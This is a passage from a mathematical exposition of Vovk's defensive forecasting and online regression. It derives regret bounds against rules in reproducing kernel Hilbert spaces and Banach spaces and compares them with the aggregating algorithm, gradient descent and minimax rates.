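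These requirements are forms of resolution and calibration. Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, calls probability forecasts well calibrated if the proportion of ones is near p among the rounds with a forecast near p. They have good resolution if the errors also average out over the rounds with similar signals. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and each signal contains the round number. Forecasts of 1/2 in every round are perfectly calibrated, but they have no resolution because they ignore the difference between odd and even rounds.

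The regret proof needs only limited calibration. Full calibration concerns every possible level of the forecast, while the second sum involves a single weight, the forecast itself. Vovk simplifies this further in *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, where calibration and resolution can hold separately, so the errors need not average out among rounds that have both a similar signal and a similar forecast.

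Suppose the outcomes were random and Predictor used their true conditional expectations as forecasts. The errors would then have mean zero given the past, and by the law of large numbers both sums would be small compared with N. Predictor does not know these expectations, and they may not exist. But the argument needs them only to apply the law of large numbers. Vovk turns this into a general recipe: find a strategy that would work if the true probabilities were known, identify the law of probability that its proof relies on, and then look for forecasts that satisfy this law on every sequence.

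### Betting against the forecasts

To find such forecasts, Vovk adds a third player, Skeptic. Predictor's forecast μ_n becomes the price of a ticket that pays y_n. Skeptic buys s_n tickets, or sells them if s_n is negative, and gains s_n(y_n − μ_n). In Glenn Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability, a law of probability corresponds to a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich, without risk of bankruptcy, whenever the law fails. If Predictor can stop that strategy from making money, the forecasts satisfy the law.

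Predictor can do this whenever the number of tickets depends continuously on the price. Before the forecast, Skeptic announces a continuous function S_n and promises to buy S_n(μ) tickets at price μ. Predictor then looks at S_n on the interval [−Y, Y].

- If S_n(μ) = 0 for some μ in the interval, Predictor forecasts that μ. Skeptic buys nothing and gains nothing.
- If S_n is positive on the whole interval, Predictor forecasts Y. Skeptic pays the highest possible price and cannot gain.
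- If S_n is negative on the whole interval, Predictor forecasts −Y. Skeptic sells at the lowest possible price and again cannot gain.

A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. This method, called defensive forecasting, ensures that Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever Reality does.

The argument fails without continuity. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket when the price is negative and sells one otherwise. Reality can answer negative forecasts with Y and all others with −Y, so Skeptic gains at least Y on every round, whatever Predictor forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who proved in 1998 that calibrated forecasting is possible on any sequence, avoided this problem by choosing forecasts at random. Vovk credits Akimichi Takemura with observing in June 2004 that continuous bets make randomisation unnecessary.

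### Bounding the accumulated errors

It remains to choose bets that would make money if either of the two sums grew too large. Write e_n = y_n − μ_n for the error. Attach to each round the pair Φ_n = (μ_n/Y, k_{x_n}), which consists of a number and a function in the RKHS. The inner product of two such pairs is the combined kernel

μμ′/Y² + k(x, x′).

Let V_n = e_1Φ_1 + … + e_nΦ_n be the accumulated error. Its two components give all the quantities the proof needs. The first component is Σ μ_i e_i divided by Y. By the reproducing property, the inner product of D with the second component is Σ D(x_i)e_i.

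Skeptic's bet in round n is

S_n(μ) = Σ_{i<n} (μμ_i/Y² + k(x_n, x_i)) e_i − (μ²/Y² + k(x_n, x_n)) μ.

The sum adjusts the forecast as if the errors made in similar earlier rounds will happen again. The subtracted term moves the forecast towards 0. Predictor chooses μ_n by the rule above, and the regret bound follows in four steps.

1. Expanding the square, ‖V_n‖² − ‖V_{n−1}‖² = 2e_n⟨Φ_n, V_{n−1}⟩ + e_n²‖Φ_n‖².
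2. By the definition of S_n, the inner product ⟨Φ_n, V_{n−1}⟩ equals S_n(μ_n) + μ_n‖Φ_n‖². The increase is therefore 2e_nS_n(μ_n) + (e_n² + 2μ_ne_n)‖Φ_n‖². The first term is twice Skeptic's gain, which is never positive. The bracket equals y_n² − μ_n², which is at most Y² − μ_n².
3. The squared length ‖Φ_n‖² = μ_n²/Y² + k(x_n, x_n) is at most 1 + c². Adding up over N rounds gives ‖V_N‖ ≤ Y √(c² + 1) √N.
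4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Σ μ_ne_n| is at most Y‖V_N‖ and |Σ D(x_n)e_n| is at most ‖D‖ ‖V_N‖. The regret is at most twice the total of these two, which is the bound in the theorem.

The rule D appears only in the fourth step, after the game is over. Predictor never searches for a good D or estimates its norm. It keeps one vector short, which limits the regret against all rules in the space at once.

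The constant can be lowered without changing the strategy. The third step throws away the term −μ_n². If c is at least 1, then (Y² − μ_n²)(μ_n²/Y² + c²) is largest when μ_n = 0, so ‖V_N‖ is at most Yc√N. In the fourth step, one can apply Cauchy–Schwarz once to the difference of the two sums, which is the inner product of V_N with the pair (−Y, D). The bound then becomes

2Yc √(‖D‖² + Y²) √N.

For the Lipschitz rules in the zigzag example, this reduces 734 to 397.

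### Two rounds by hand

Let Y = 1 and take the kernel k of H¹([0, 1]), so that the combined kernel is μμ′ + k(x, x′). In the first round there are no earlier errors, so S_1(μ) = −(μ² + k(x_1, x_1))μ. This is zero only at μ = 0, so the first forecast is always 0.

Suppose that the first signal is 0 and the first outcome is 1. The error is 1, and in the second round

S_2(μ) = k(x_2, 0) − k(x_2, x_2)μ − μ³.

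The forecast is the root of this cubic, and it depends on the new signal.

| Second signal | k(x_2, 0) | k(x_2, x_2) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | 1.082 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.851 | 1.313 | 0.53 |

The subtracted term in S_n makes the forecast cautious, even at the signal where Predictor has already seen the outcome 1. Without that term, S_2 would be a positive constant and Predictor would forecast 1 at every signal after a single observation. This more aggressive variant has its own guarantee, which depends on the loss of the benchmark rule.

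The forecast at the signal 1 is 0.53 because functions of small norm cannot change much between 0 and 1. If the second signal is 1 and the outcome is −1, Predictor's error is −1.53. In the third round, Predictor would forecast −0.49 at the signal 1 and almost 0 at the signal 0, although the only outcome at 0 was 1. A smooth rule that fits both outcomes, such as 1 − 2x, has norm 2.08, and two examples are weak evidence for it.

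For a rule of norm 1, such as sin x or the constant 1, the theorem bounds the average regret by 6.1/√N. This bound falls below 1 after about 37 rounds and below 0.1 after about 3,700. With the sharper constant of 3.2, it does so after about 11 and 1,050 rounds.

In the five-round game from the first section, the kernel strategy forecasts 0, −0.35, −0.32, 0.49 and 0.51. Its total loss is 1.44, of which 1.25 comes from round 3. Copying the outcome of the nearest earlier signal gives a loss of 1.80, and mixing the two rules D₁ and D₂ gives 0.57. The kernel strategy's regret against D₁ is 1.28, far below the theorem's limit of 21 for five rounds.

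### Running the strategy

In round n, Predictor evaluates the kernel at n − 1 pairs of signals and solves a cubic. Perdomo and Recht describe the general version, where S_n may be any continuous function. Predictor first checks the ends of the interval and, if neither is suitable, halves the interval repeatedly until it has located the root closely enough. Errors in the root that shrink polynomially in n leave the order of the regret unchanged. If the kernel comes from a list of d features, Predictor can store the accumulated error as d numbers, and the computation per round no longer grows with n.

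They also point out that guarantees of this type are easy to combine. The proof above controls two sums by joining two feature maps into one, and adding a third map would control a third sum. Predictor could then aim for both low regret and forecasts that are calibrated at every level, in a smoothed sense. The constant grows with each added map because ‖Φ_n‖² increases.

Smoothed calibration requires a lot of data. For outcomes 0 and 1, Vovk considers forecasts that fall in a short interval, with weights that decline linearly to zero around its ends. If the interval has length 0.2 and each decline spans 0.1, his bound on the weighted sum of errors after N rounds is about 2.58√N, or 258 after 10,000 rounds. If the interval contains 2,000 forecasts, their average error is at most about 0.13, but if it contains only 200, the bound is useless. In general, the bound is useful only when the number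 of forecasts in the interval is much larger than √N.

### Better calibrated than the truth

Defensive forecasts can pass these tests more easily than the true probabilities. For outcomes 0 and 1 and forecasts p_n, Vovk proves that a strategy of the same kind keeps ‖V_N‖² below Σ p_n(1 − p_n)‖Φ_n‖². If the outcomes were random and each p_n were the true probability, ‖V_N‖² would equal this sum on average. But if the p_n also stayed away from 0 and 1, ‖V_N‖² would exceed any fixed multiple of N again and again, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

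In the simplest case Φ_n = 1, and the only requirement is that the sum of the errors be small. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the errors of the true forecast 1/2 have a sum with standard deviation 500. If the first section's strategy of repeating the previous outcome starts with 1/2, its errors always add up to exactly 1/2 or −1/2. Yet its forecasts are worse, with an average loss of 1/2 per round compared with 1/4 for the true probability. The fault shows up in the calibration sum from the regret proof, Σ μ_ne_n, which is about −N/4 for this strategy. With richer features the defensive forecasts are much more sensible, but they still do better on the test than the true probabilities. Vovk says that the true probabilities must be superior in some other equally important respect, and that it is unclear which. He calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm.

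He also shows that Reality has a strategy that keeps ‖V_N‖² at or above the same sum, whatever the forecaster does, so the bound on the accumulated errors is the best possible. The regret bound may not be, because its proof has already dropped the term (D − μ)².

### Gradient descent and the aggregating algorithm

Gradient descent in an RKHS starts from the rule 0 and adds ηe_nk_{x_n} to it after each round, where η is a fixed step size. Its forecast is η Σ_{i<n} k(x_n, x_i)e_i. When S_n has a root, the equation S_n(μ_n) = 0 gives the defensive forecast a similar form:

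μ_n = Σ_{i<n} k(x_n, x_i)e_i / (k(x_n, x_n) + μ_n²/Y² − Σ_{i<n} μ_ie_i/Y²).

Both methods add up past errors, weighted by similarity, but defensive forecasting adjusts its step size. If earlier forecasts were too extreme, the last sum is negative, so the denominator grows and later forecasts become more moderate. The denominator shrinks if the earlier forecasts were too moderate. Vovk remarks that defensive forecasting seems closer to gradient descent than to Bayesian methods. Perdomo and Recht also see a resemblance, though they know of no way to derive gradient descent from defensive forecasting.

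The Bayesian alternative is a kernel version of the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster. Gammerman, Kalnishkan and Vovk (2012), in *On-line Prediction with Kernels and the Complexity Approximation Principle*, rewrote that forecaster so that the signals occur only in inner products, and then replaced the inner products by a kernel. The forecast is

μ_n = ỹ′(aI + K)⁻¹k̃,

where ỹ = (y_1, …, y_{n−1}, 0), K is the matrix of all values k(x_i, x_j) up to round n, and k̃ lists the values k(x_i, x_n). As in the linear case, this is ridge regression with the current signal added as if its outcome were 0. After one outcome of 1 at the signal 0, with a = 1 and the kernel of H¹([0, 1]), the forecasts are 0.36 at the signal 0 and 0.18 at the signal 1, about half or less of the defensive ones.

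The regret against D is at most

a‖D‖² + Y² ln det(I + K/a),

where K now covers all N rounds. If a stays fixed, the logarithm can grow in proportion to N. This happens when the signals are so unlike one another that k(x_i, x_j) = 0 for every pair. But if Predictor knows N and a limit d on the norm of the rules, it can set a = (Yc/d)√N. The determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, so the logarithmic term is at most Y²c²N/a, and the whole bound comes to 2Ycd√N.

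To do without N and d, Vovk mixes the forecasters for all positive values of a, using the density c²/(a + c²)² as the initial weights. As N grows, the regret against a fixed nonzero rule D is then at most

2Yc‖D‖ √(N + 2) + (3/2)Y² ln N + c²‖D‖²/4

plus a constant multiple of Y². The terms after the first are the price of not knowing N and the norm.

The table compares the leading terms of the bounds for Y = 1 when the comparison rule loses 1 per round. The two gradient descent results come from Cesa-Bianchi, Long and Warmuth and from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile. Vovk restated both in terms of RKHSs.

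| Method | What Predictor fixes in advance | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Norm at most 1/c | 9.2√N |
| Gradient descent, Auer and colleagues | Norm at most U | 5.7cU√N |
| Kernel aggregating algorithm, one value of a | N, and norm at most d | 2cd√N |
| Kernel aggregating algorithm, all values of a | Nothing | 2c‖D‖√N |
| Defensive forecasting | Nothing | 2√(c² + 1)(‖D‖ + 1)√N |

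For small N, Vovk's mixture has an exact bound in terms of special functions. With N = 100, this bound is 24.7 for rules with c‖D‖ = 1 and 60.3 for rules with c‖D‖ = 3. In H¹([0, 1]), the theorem on defensive forecasting gives 57 and 110 for the same rules. The bound of 110 is useless, since always forecasting 0 loses at most 100. With the sharper constant, the bounds for defensive forecasting are 30 and 64. Most of the aggregating algorithm's apparent advantage at this sample size therefore comes from the loose final steps in the proof for defensive forecasting.

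Later work has improved the aggregating approach. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) combines kernel forecasters into an algorithm that needs no limit on the norm and does not depend on the units of measurement. Its guarantee is within a small log log term of the guarantee for the best value of *a*, and its worst-case regret is still of order √N. Rokhlin and Karapetyants (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Online Regression in RKHS*, let the competing rule change over time, and their bound depends on the total distance it travels, measured in the RKHS norm. They replace the space with a finite-dimensional subspace and run discounted versions of the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster on it.

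### What the lower bound proves

The first section's game with signals at x_n = 2n and triangular bumps also shows that the factor 2Yc‖D‖ cannot be improved in general. Vovk uses the kernel c² max(1 − |x − x′|, 0) on the real line, whose embedding constant is c. For any N, any d up to (Y/c)√N and any strategy for Predictor, there is a rule D of norm d against which the regret is at least

2Ycd√N − c²d².

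For a fixed norm, the leading term is exactly that of the aggregating algorithm.

For every c, some RKHS has this lower bound, so Predictor cannot have a better bound that depends on the space only through c. A particular RKHS may still allow much less regret. In Vovk's example, signals two units apart have kernel value 0, so the earlier outcomes contain no information about the next one. The Sobolev space on the whole line is nearly as bad, because its kernel ½ exp(−|t − t′|) is close to 0 when Reality spaces the signals widely.

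The interval [0, 1] is too short for Reality to do this. The kernel of H¹([0, 1]) never falls below 0.85, and N separate bumps have to be about 1/N wide. With Y = 1, bumps that fit all N outcomes have slopes of about 2N, so the rule's norm is about 2N instead of (1/c)√N. The theorem already allows a regret of order N^(3/2) against a rule of that norm, so the construction does not show whether √N is necessary for rules of moderate norm.

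Rokhlin and Karapetyants cite a recent analysis of the kernel aggregating algorithm on Sobolev spaces of smoothness s, for signals of dimension m and s > m/2. The regret is of order N^(m/(2s+m)), up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N. For H¹([0, 1]), the exponent is therefore 1/3 instead of 1/2. For the still smoother functions in the space of a Gaussian kernel, they cite a bound of order (ln N)^(m+1). When m = 1, this has the same order as the metric entropy bound for analytic functions.

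## Competing with rougher functions in a Banach space

W^{s,p} denotes the fractional Sobolev space with smoothness s and exponent p. For one-dimensional signals, the kernel strategy works with W^{s,2} only when s is above 1/2. When s is below 1/2, a spike of height 1 and small width w has a norm of order w^(1/2−s), which tends to 0 as w shrinks, so evaluating a rule at a point is not continuous.

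Brownian paths lie at this edge. They almost surely belong to W^{s,2} for every s below 1/2, as *Modulation spaces, Wiener amalgam spaces, and Brownian motions* (2010) explains, but not to W^{1/2,2}. The exclusion from W^{1/2,2} follows from a theorem in *On Besov regularity of Brownian motions in infinite dimensions* (2008) about Besov spaces, which refine the Sobolev spaces by adding a third index q. At smoothness 1/2 and any finite p, Brownian paths belong to the Besov space with q = ∞ but to none with finite q. Fractional Brownian motion has an adjustable index H between 0 and 1, and *The Critical Smoothness of Generalized Functions* (2020) gives its smoothness as exactly H, so its paths are rougher than Brownian paths when H is below 1/2.

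### Why no other Hilbert space will do

Choosing a different Hilbert space does not remove the obstacle. Schölpple and Steinwart (2023) proved in *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* that no RKHS with a bounded kernel contains all Hölder continuous functions of order s on an m-dimensional cube if s < m/2. Such a space does exist if s > m/2.

For m = 1, we can see why by placing N triangular bumps side by side on [0, 1], each of width 1/N and height N^(−s), and turning any of them upside down. The resulting function has Hölder norm at most 2 whichever bumps we turn. If a Hilbert space contained all Hölder functions of order s, its norm would be at most some constant K times the Hölder norm, so all these functions would have Hilbert norm at most 2K.

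In a Hilbert space, however, the squared norm of the sum, averaged over all choices of signs, equals the sum of the squared norms of the bumps. A bump of height N^(−s) has norm at least N^(−s)/c, where c is the embedding constant, so the average for N bumps is at least N^(1−2s)/c². When s is below 1/2, this bound grows without limit as N increases and eventually exceeds 4K².

An m-dimensional cube can hold N^m such bumps, so the limit becomes m/2. In three or more dimensions, no RKHS with a bounded kernel contains even all the Lipschitz functions. *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces Cannot Contain all Continuous Functions* (2020) shows that no RKHS, whether or not its kernel is bounded, contains all the continuous functions on an uncountable compact metric space.

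### How round the unit ball is

To compete with rougher rules, Vovk keeps defensive forecasting but gives up the inner product. He replaces it with a condition on the shape of the unit ball, the set of rules with norm at most 1. The modulus of convexity, which James Clarkson introduced in 1936, measures how round this ball is. For ε between 0 and 2 it is

δ(ε) = the infimum of 1 − ‖(u + v)/2‖ over all u and v with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1 and ‖u − v‖ = ε.

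We join two points of the unit sphere by a chord of length ε and measure how far below the sphere its midpoint lies. In a Hilbert space this distance is 1 − √(1 − ε²/4), which is at least ε²/8. The smallest such distance is no larger in any other Banach space.

In the plane with the norm (|a|⁴ + |b|⁴)^(1/4), the unit ball looks like a square with rounded corners. A chord of length 0.2 across the flattest part of its boundary has a midpoint 0.000025 below the boundary, compared with 0.005 for a circle. With the norm max(|a|, |b|), the ball is a square. The midpoint of a chord along one side is on the boundary, so δ(ε) = 0.

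Clarkson's bound for the L^p spaces, whose norm is the p-th root of ∫|f|^p, implies that δ(ε) ≥ (ε/2)^p/p for p ≥ 2. The same bound holds for the fractional Sobolev spaces, because the Sobolev norm of f is the L^p norm of a single function on a larger domain that combines the values f(x) with the difference quotients (f(x) − f(y))/|x − y|^s.

The unit sphere of a Hölder space contains line segments. On [0, 1], for example, the constant rule 1 and the rule x both have Hölder norm 1. Their difference and their midpoint also have norm 1, so the modulus of convexity δ satisfies δ(1) = 0.

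### The theorem and the strategy

Suppose that the benchmark class is a Banach space with a finite embedding constant c, and that δ(ε) ≥ (ε/2)^p/p for some p from 2 upwards. Vovk proved that Predictor has a strategy whose average regret is at most

40Y √(c² + 1) (‖D‖ + Y) N^(−1/p)

for every N and every rule D in the space. With p = 2 the rate is the familiar 1/√N, and it becomes slower as p increases and the ball becomes flatter.

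The strategy again keeps a record of accumulated errors. In the Hilbert case the record contained the function Σ e_i k_{x_i}, where e_i = y_i − μ_i. In a Banach space the evaluation k_x belongs to the dual space instead of the space itself. The dual space consists of the continuous linear operations that turn rules into numbers. The sum is now the operation that turns a rule D into Σ e_i D(x_i), and its norm is the largest value of Σ e_i D(x_i) over rules D of norm 1. As before, let V_n be the pair that consists of Σ μ_i e_i / Y and this operation. In round n, Predictor proceeds as follows.

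1. For each possible forecast μ, compute the length that V_n would have if the outcome were −Y, and the length if it were Y.
2. Announce a forecast that makes the two lengths equal.
3. If no forecast in [−Y, Y] does so, one extreme outcome gives the greater length at every μ. Forecast that outcome.

In the third case V_n cannot be longer than V_{n−1}. If the forecast is right, the error is zero and the length stays the same, while the opposite outcome makes V_n shorter. Outcomes between −Y and Y need no separate treatment, because length is a convex function of the outcome and so is greatest at −Y or Y.

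In a Hilbert space, we can square the two lengths and cancel the common terms, which leaves the equation S_n(μ) = 0 from the previous section. This strategy therefore generalises the earlier one, but it is harder to compute. A reproducing kernel gives the necessary inner products by a formula. Vovk replaces it with a "Banach kernel", which assigns to every finite list of signals a norm on lists of coefficients, and computing one value of that norm generally requires maximising over a function space.

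### Where the exponent comes from

The proof requires the dual space to be smooth, meaning that its unit ball has no sharp corners. Flat sides on a space's unit ball correspond to corners on the dual ball. For example, the norm max(|a|, |b|) has a square unit ball, and its dual norm, |a| + |b|, has a diamond. From the diamond's corner (1, 0), a sideways step of length τ in either direction increases the dual norm from 1 to 1 + τ. The same step increases the Euclidean norm, whose unit ball is round, only to √(1 + τ²), or about 1 + τ²/2 for small τ.

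Joram Lindenstrauss found an exact relation between the convexity of a space and the smoothness of its dual. Vovk uses it to show that if δ(ε) ≥ (ε/2)^p/p, then two opposite steps of length τ from a point of norm 1 in the dual end at points whose average norm is at most 1 + τ^q/q. Here q = p/(p − 1), which equals 2 when p = 2 and approaches 1 as p grows.

Now let g be the length of V_{n−1} and let f be the common length that V_n would have after either extreme outcome. The two possible positions of V_n are the ends of a chord of the sphere of radius f, and V_{n−1} lies on this chord. The chord has length 2Y‖Φ_n‖, where Φ_n = (μ_n/Y, k_{x_n}). On a smooth sphere a short chord stays close to the surface, so g cannot be much less than f. In the notation of the proof,

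f − g ≤ 2a (2Y‖Φ_n‖)^q / f^(q−1),

where a is a constant. The longer the record already is, the less a new error can add to it. It follows that f^q exceeds g^q by at most 2aq(2Y‖Φ_n‖)^q. Vovk's induction adds up these increases, and after N rounds the length of V_N is at most a constant times N^(1/q).

The rest is as in the Hilbert case. The total regret is at most 2(‖D‖ + Y)‖V_N‖, which is of order N^(1/q) = N^(1−1/p). The average regret is therefore of order N^(−1/p).

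This exponent is the best possible for spaces in general. Let the signals be the positive integers, and let the norm of a rule be the p-th root of Σ|D(n)|^p. This space satisfies the condition of the theorem with c = 1. Suppose that Reality never repeats a signal and chooses outcomes as in the first section's game with triangular bumps. Consider the rule that equals αy_n at the nth signal for n ≤ N and 0 elsewhere. Its norm is αYN^(1/p), and Predictor's regret against it is again at least (2α − α²)Y²N. For a fixed norm d, the average regret is therefore at least 2YdN^(−1/p) − d²N^(−2/p). A Sobolev space is different because its rules take similar values at neighbouring signals.

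The same exponent describes how fast random sums can grow in Banach spaces. A space has martingale type q if there is a constant C such that, for every sequence of random steps with mean zero given the past, the expected q-th power of the length of their sum is at most C times the sum of the expected q-th powers of their lengths. *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (2015) notes that Hilbert spaces have martingale type 2 and that every space has martingale type 1 by the triangle inequality. *On the Universality of Online Mirror Descent* (2011) shows that low regret also implies the corresponding martingale type in online convex optimisation, a related game with convex losses.

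### Hölder continuous rules

Since Hölder spaces have flat balls, the theorem does not apply to them directly. They do lie inside Sobolev spaces of slightly lower smoothness. Suppose that D has Hölder norm C of order s on [0, 1], and choose s′ below s. The difference quotient in the Sobolev norm is then at most C|x − y|^(s−s′), and integrating its p-th power gives

‖D‖_{s′,p} ≤ C (1 + 2/((s − s′)p))^(1/p).

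The same calculation works on any bounded domain in m dimensions, with a different constant in place of 2.

Predictor wants the smallest possible p, but the theory requires s′ > m/p. For s up to m/2, Vovk therefore takes p slightly above m/s and chooses s′ between m/p and s. The average regret is then of order N^(−s/m+ε) for any ε > 0. When s is above m/2, Predictor can take p = 2, and the bound stays at N^(−1/2) however smooth the rule is.

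Reducing ε makes the constant larger. For s = 0.4 and m = 1, taking p = 3 and s′ = 0.36 gives the rate N^(−0.33) and increases the bound on the norm by a factor of 2.6. With p = 2.6 and s′ = 0.39, the rate improves to N^(−0.38), but the factor rises to 5.3. The embedding constant also grows as s′ approaches 1/p.

For rules about as rough as Brownian paths, p is slightly above 2 and the defensive forecasting bound on total regret is of order ‖D‖√N, apart from the ε. The metric entropy bound is of order (‖D‖N)^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the defensive forecasting bound is smaller unless the rule's norm ‖D‖ exceeds about √N.

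### What the constants do

For Sobolev spaces, Vovk's proof gives the constant 4 × 8.68^(1−1/p) in place of 40. On [0, 1] the embedding constant is at least 1, because the constant rule 1 has norm 1. With p = 4 and Y = ‖D‖ = 1, the bound on average regret is therefore at least 57.2 N^(−1/4). Always forecasting 0 guarantees an average regret of at most 1, and the theorem improves on this only after more than 10.7 million rounds. The bound reaches 0.1 only after more than 100 billion rounds.

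These numbers describe the bound, not the strategy's performance. When p = 2, the strategy is the same as in the previous section. The Hilbert-space proof gives a constant of 2 and the Banach-space proof gives 11.8, so the Banach-space bound needs about 35 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The number 8.68 is 2 × 4.34, where the 2 comes from converting between two definitions of smoothness and the 4.34 comes from joining the two components of V_n into one space.

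For Sobolev spaces, a shorter argument avoids both losses. Let Predictor combine the two components of V_n by adding their q-th powers instead of their squares, and otherwise follow the same strategy. For q between 1 and 2, all real numbers satisfy

|a + b|^q + |a − b|^q ≤ 2|a|^q + 2|b|^q.

The dual norm inherits this inequality. Together with the convexity of ‖V‖^q, it implies that an error e changes the record by a limited amount:

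‖V_{n−1} + eΦ_n‖^q ≤ ‖V_{n−1}‖^q + eℓ + 2|e|^q ‖Φ_n‖^q,

where ℓ does not depend on e. The two extreme outcomes give errors of opposite signs but the same length, so a suitable weighted average of the two inequalities eliminates ℓ. Then ‖V_n‖^q exceeds ‖V_{n−1}‖^q by at most 2Y^q‖Φ_n‖^q, and the average regret is at most

2Y (2 + 2c^q)^(1/q) (‖D‖^p + Y^p)^(1/p) N^(−1/p).

With p = 4 and Y = ‖D‖ = c = 1, this is 6.73 N^(−1/4), which falls below 1 after 2,048 rounds.

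The next table compares the three bounds for the space of rules on the positive integers, where c is exactly 1 and all of the bounds apply. It uses p = 4, Y = 1 and a rule of norm 1.

| Rounds | Vovk's bound on average regret | Bound from the shorter argument | Regret that Reality can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

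The proof therefore accounts for much of the apparent weakness, but not for the slow rate, since the last column shrinks at the same rate as the others.

### Reaching the same rate by other methods

Predictor can also compete with rough rules by using a Hilbert space that does not contain them. Let D be Hölder continuous of order s below 1/2 on [0, 1], and let D_h be a smoother rule obtained by averaging D over intervals of width h. The two rules differ by at most about h^s. For u slightly above 1/2, the norm of D_h in W^{u,2} is of order h^(s−u). If Predictor runs the kernel strategy for W^{u,2}, its average regret against D is at most of order

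h^s + h^(s−u) N^(−1/2).

With h = N^(−1/(2u)), both terms are N^(−s/(2u)), and the exponent approaches −s as u approaches 1/2. This is the rate in the Hölder corollary. The width h appears only in the analysis, so Predictor does not need to know s.

Banach methods have a clearer advantage for Sobolev spaces with finite p. Zadorozhnyi, Gaillard and colleagues analysed kernel methods on these classes in *Online nonparametric regression with Sobolev kernels* (2021). For s = 0.3, p = 4 and m = 1, their bound on total regret is of order N^0.9, apart from an ε in the exponent. For the same class, Vovk can use a smaller p, just above 1/s, and obtain a bound only slightly above N^0.7.

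Vovk's Predictor has to know s in advance to do this. So does the algorithm in *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (Gaillard and Gerchinovitz, 2015), which removed the ε. *Minimax Adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression over Besov Spaces* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2025) gives an algorithm that removes the ε without needing to know s, p or the Besov norm ‖D‖. It represents a rule as a sum of wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales, and adjusts each wavelet's coefficient with a gradient step that needs no tuning. Only wavelets that are nonzero at the current signal need an update, so the work per round grows as log N. If s is below m/2 and p is above 2, the total regret is of order ‖D‖N^(1−s/m). The user still has to fix N and choose wavelets smoother than the competing rules.

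## The best possible rate for each degree of smoothness

For Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], defensive forecasting and mixing a single ε-net both guarantee a total regret of order √N, and the kernel aggregating algorithm guarantees roughly N^(1/3). These are upper bounds, so to determine whether a better strategy exists, we also need a lower bound that applies to every strategy.

### Minimax regret

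The minimax regret of a benchmark class is the total regret after N rounds when both players play as well as possible:

V_N = sup_{x_1} inf_{μ_1} sup_{y_1} … sup_{x_N} inf_{μ_N} sup_{y_N} [ Σ (y_n − μ_n)² − inf_D Σ (y_n − D(x_n))² ].

The suprema and infima follow the order of play. Reality picks x_1 to make the final regret large, Predictor picks μ_1 to make it small, Reality picks y_1, and so on. The last infimum runs over the rules D in the class. Predictor can guarantee regret of at most V_N, or a bound as close to V_N as we like, against every rule in the class, and no strategy can guarantee less.

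For example, let Y = 1, let the class contain only the constant forecasts 1 and −1, and let the game last one round. Predictor should forecast 0, which gives a regret of at most 1, reached when the outcome is 1 or −1. Any other forecast allows a larger regret. The aggregating algorithm's general bound for two rules is 2 ln 2, about 1.39.

For function classes an exact calculation is usually out of reach, so the theory looks for the rate at which V_N grows. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, found this rate for classes of almost any size. If the rules have smoothness s on an m-dimensional box and their norms stay below a fixed limit, the best possible average regret is of order

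- N^(−2s/(2s+m)) when s is above m/2, and
- N^(−s/m) when s is below m/2,

apart from logarithmic factors. Multiplying by N gives the total regret. For one-dimensional signals, the table compares the exponents of N in the total regret.

| Smoothness s | Mixing one ε-net | Defensive forecasting | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
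| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The exponents for defensive forecasting hold to within an arbitrarily small ε, so the method is essentially optimal for rules no smoother than a Brownian path, but not for smoother ones. A single ε-net is never optimal. For s = 2 and a million rounds, the three entries correspond to regrets of 100, 1,000 and 16, ignoring constant factors.

In high dimensions, the best possible rate is only slightly better than that of a single net. For Lipschitz rules of ten variables, the best exponent is 0.9, compared with 0.91 for a single net. Even with the best method, halving the average regret then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

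### Forcing regret with coin tosses

The lower bound for rough rules has a short proof. Let Y = 1 and m = 1. Suppose Reality plays the signals x_n = n/N in order and chooses each outcome, 1 or −1, by tossing a fair coin. If Predictor forecasts μ, the expected loss on the round is 1 + μ², so the expected total loss of any strategy is at least N.

Once the coins have landed, let D be the rule with

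D(x_n) = ½ N^(−s) y_n

and straight lines between these points. Two values of D differ by at most N^(−s), and two different signals are at least 1/N apart, so the Hölder norm of order s is at most 1 for any s up to 1. On each round D loses (1 − ½N^(−s))². The expected regret against the best rule of norm 1 is therefore at least

N^(1−s) − ¼ N^(1−2s).

With N = 10,000 and s = 1/4, this is 1,000 − 25 = 975. The bound holds even if Predictor knows all the signals in advance, knows that the coins are fair and has unlimited computing power. In m dimensions, N signals on a grid are N^(−1/m) apart, which changes the leading term to N^(1−s/m).

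In 2005 Vovk left open whether any strategy could improve on his exponent for Hölder continuous rules. The coin argument shows that, when s is at most m/2, no strategy can improve on it by more than the ε.

For s = 1 the same construction gives a regret of only about 1, because a Lipschitz rule cannot move far between neighbouring signals. Reality does better by using fewer signals and repeating them. Suppose that it plays K evenly spaced signals, N/K times each, and still tosses a coin for every outcome. At each signal the sum of the outcomes is typically about √(N/K) in absolute value. The rule that takes the value ½K^(−s) with the sign of that sum can exploit this surplus. The expected regret against it is approximately

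√(2N/π) K^(1/2−s) − ¼ N K^(−2s).

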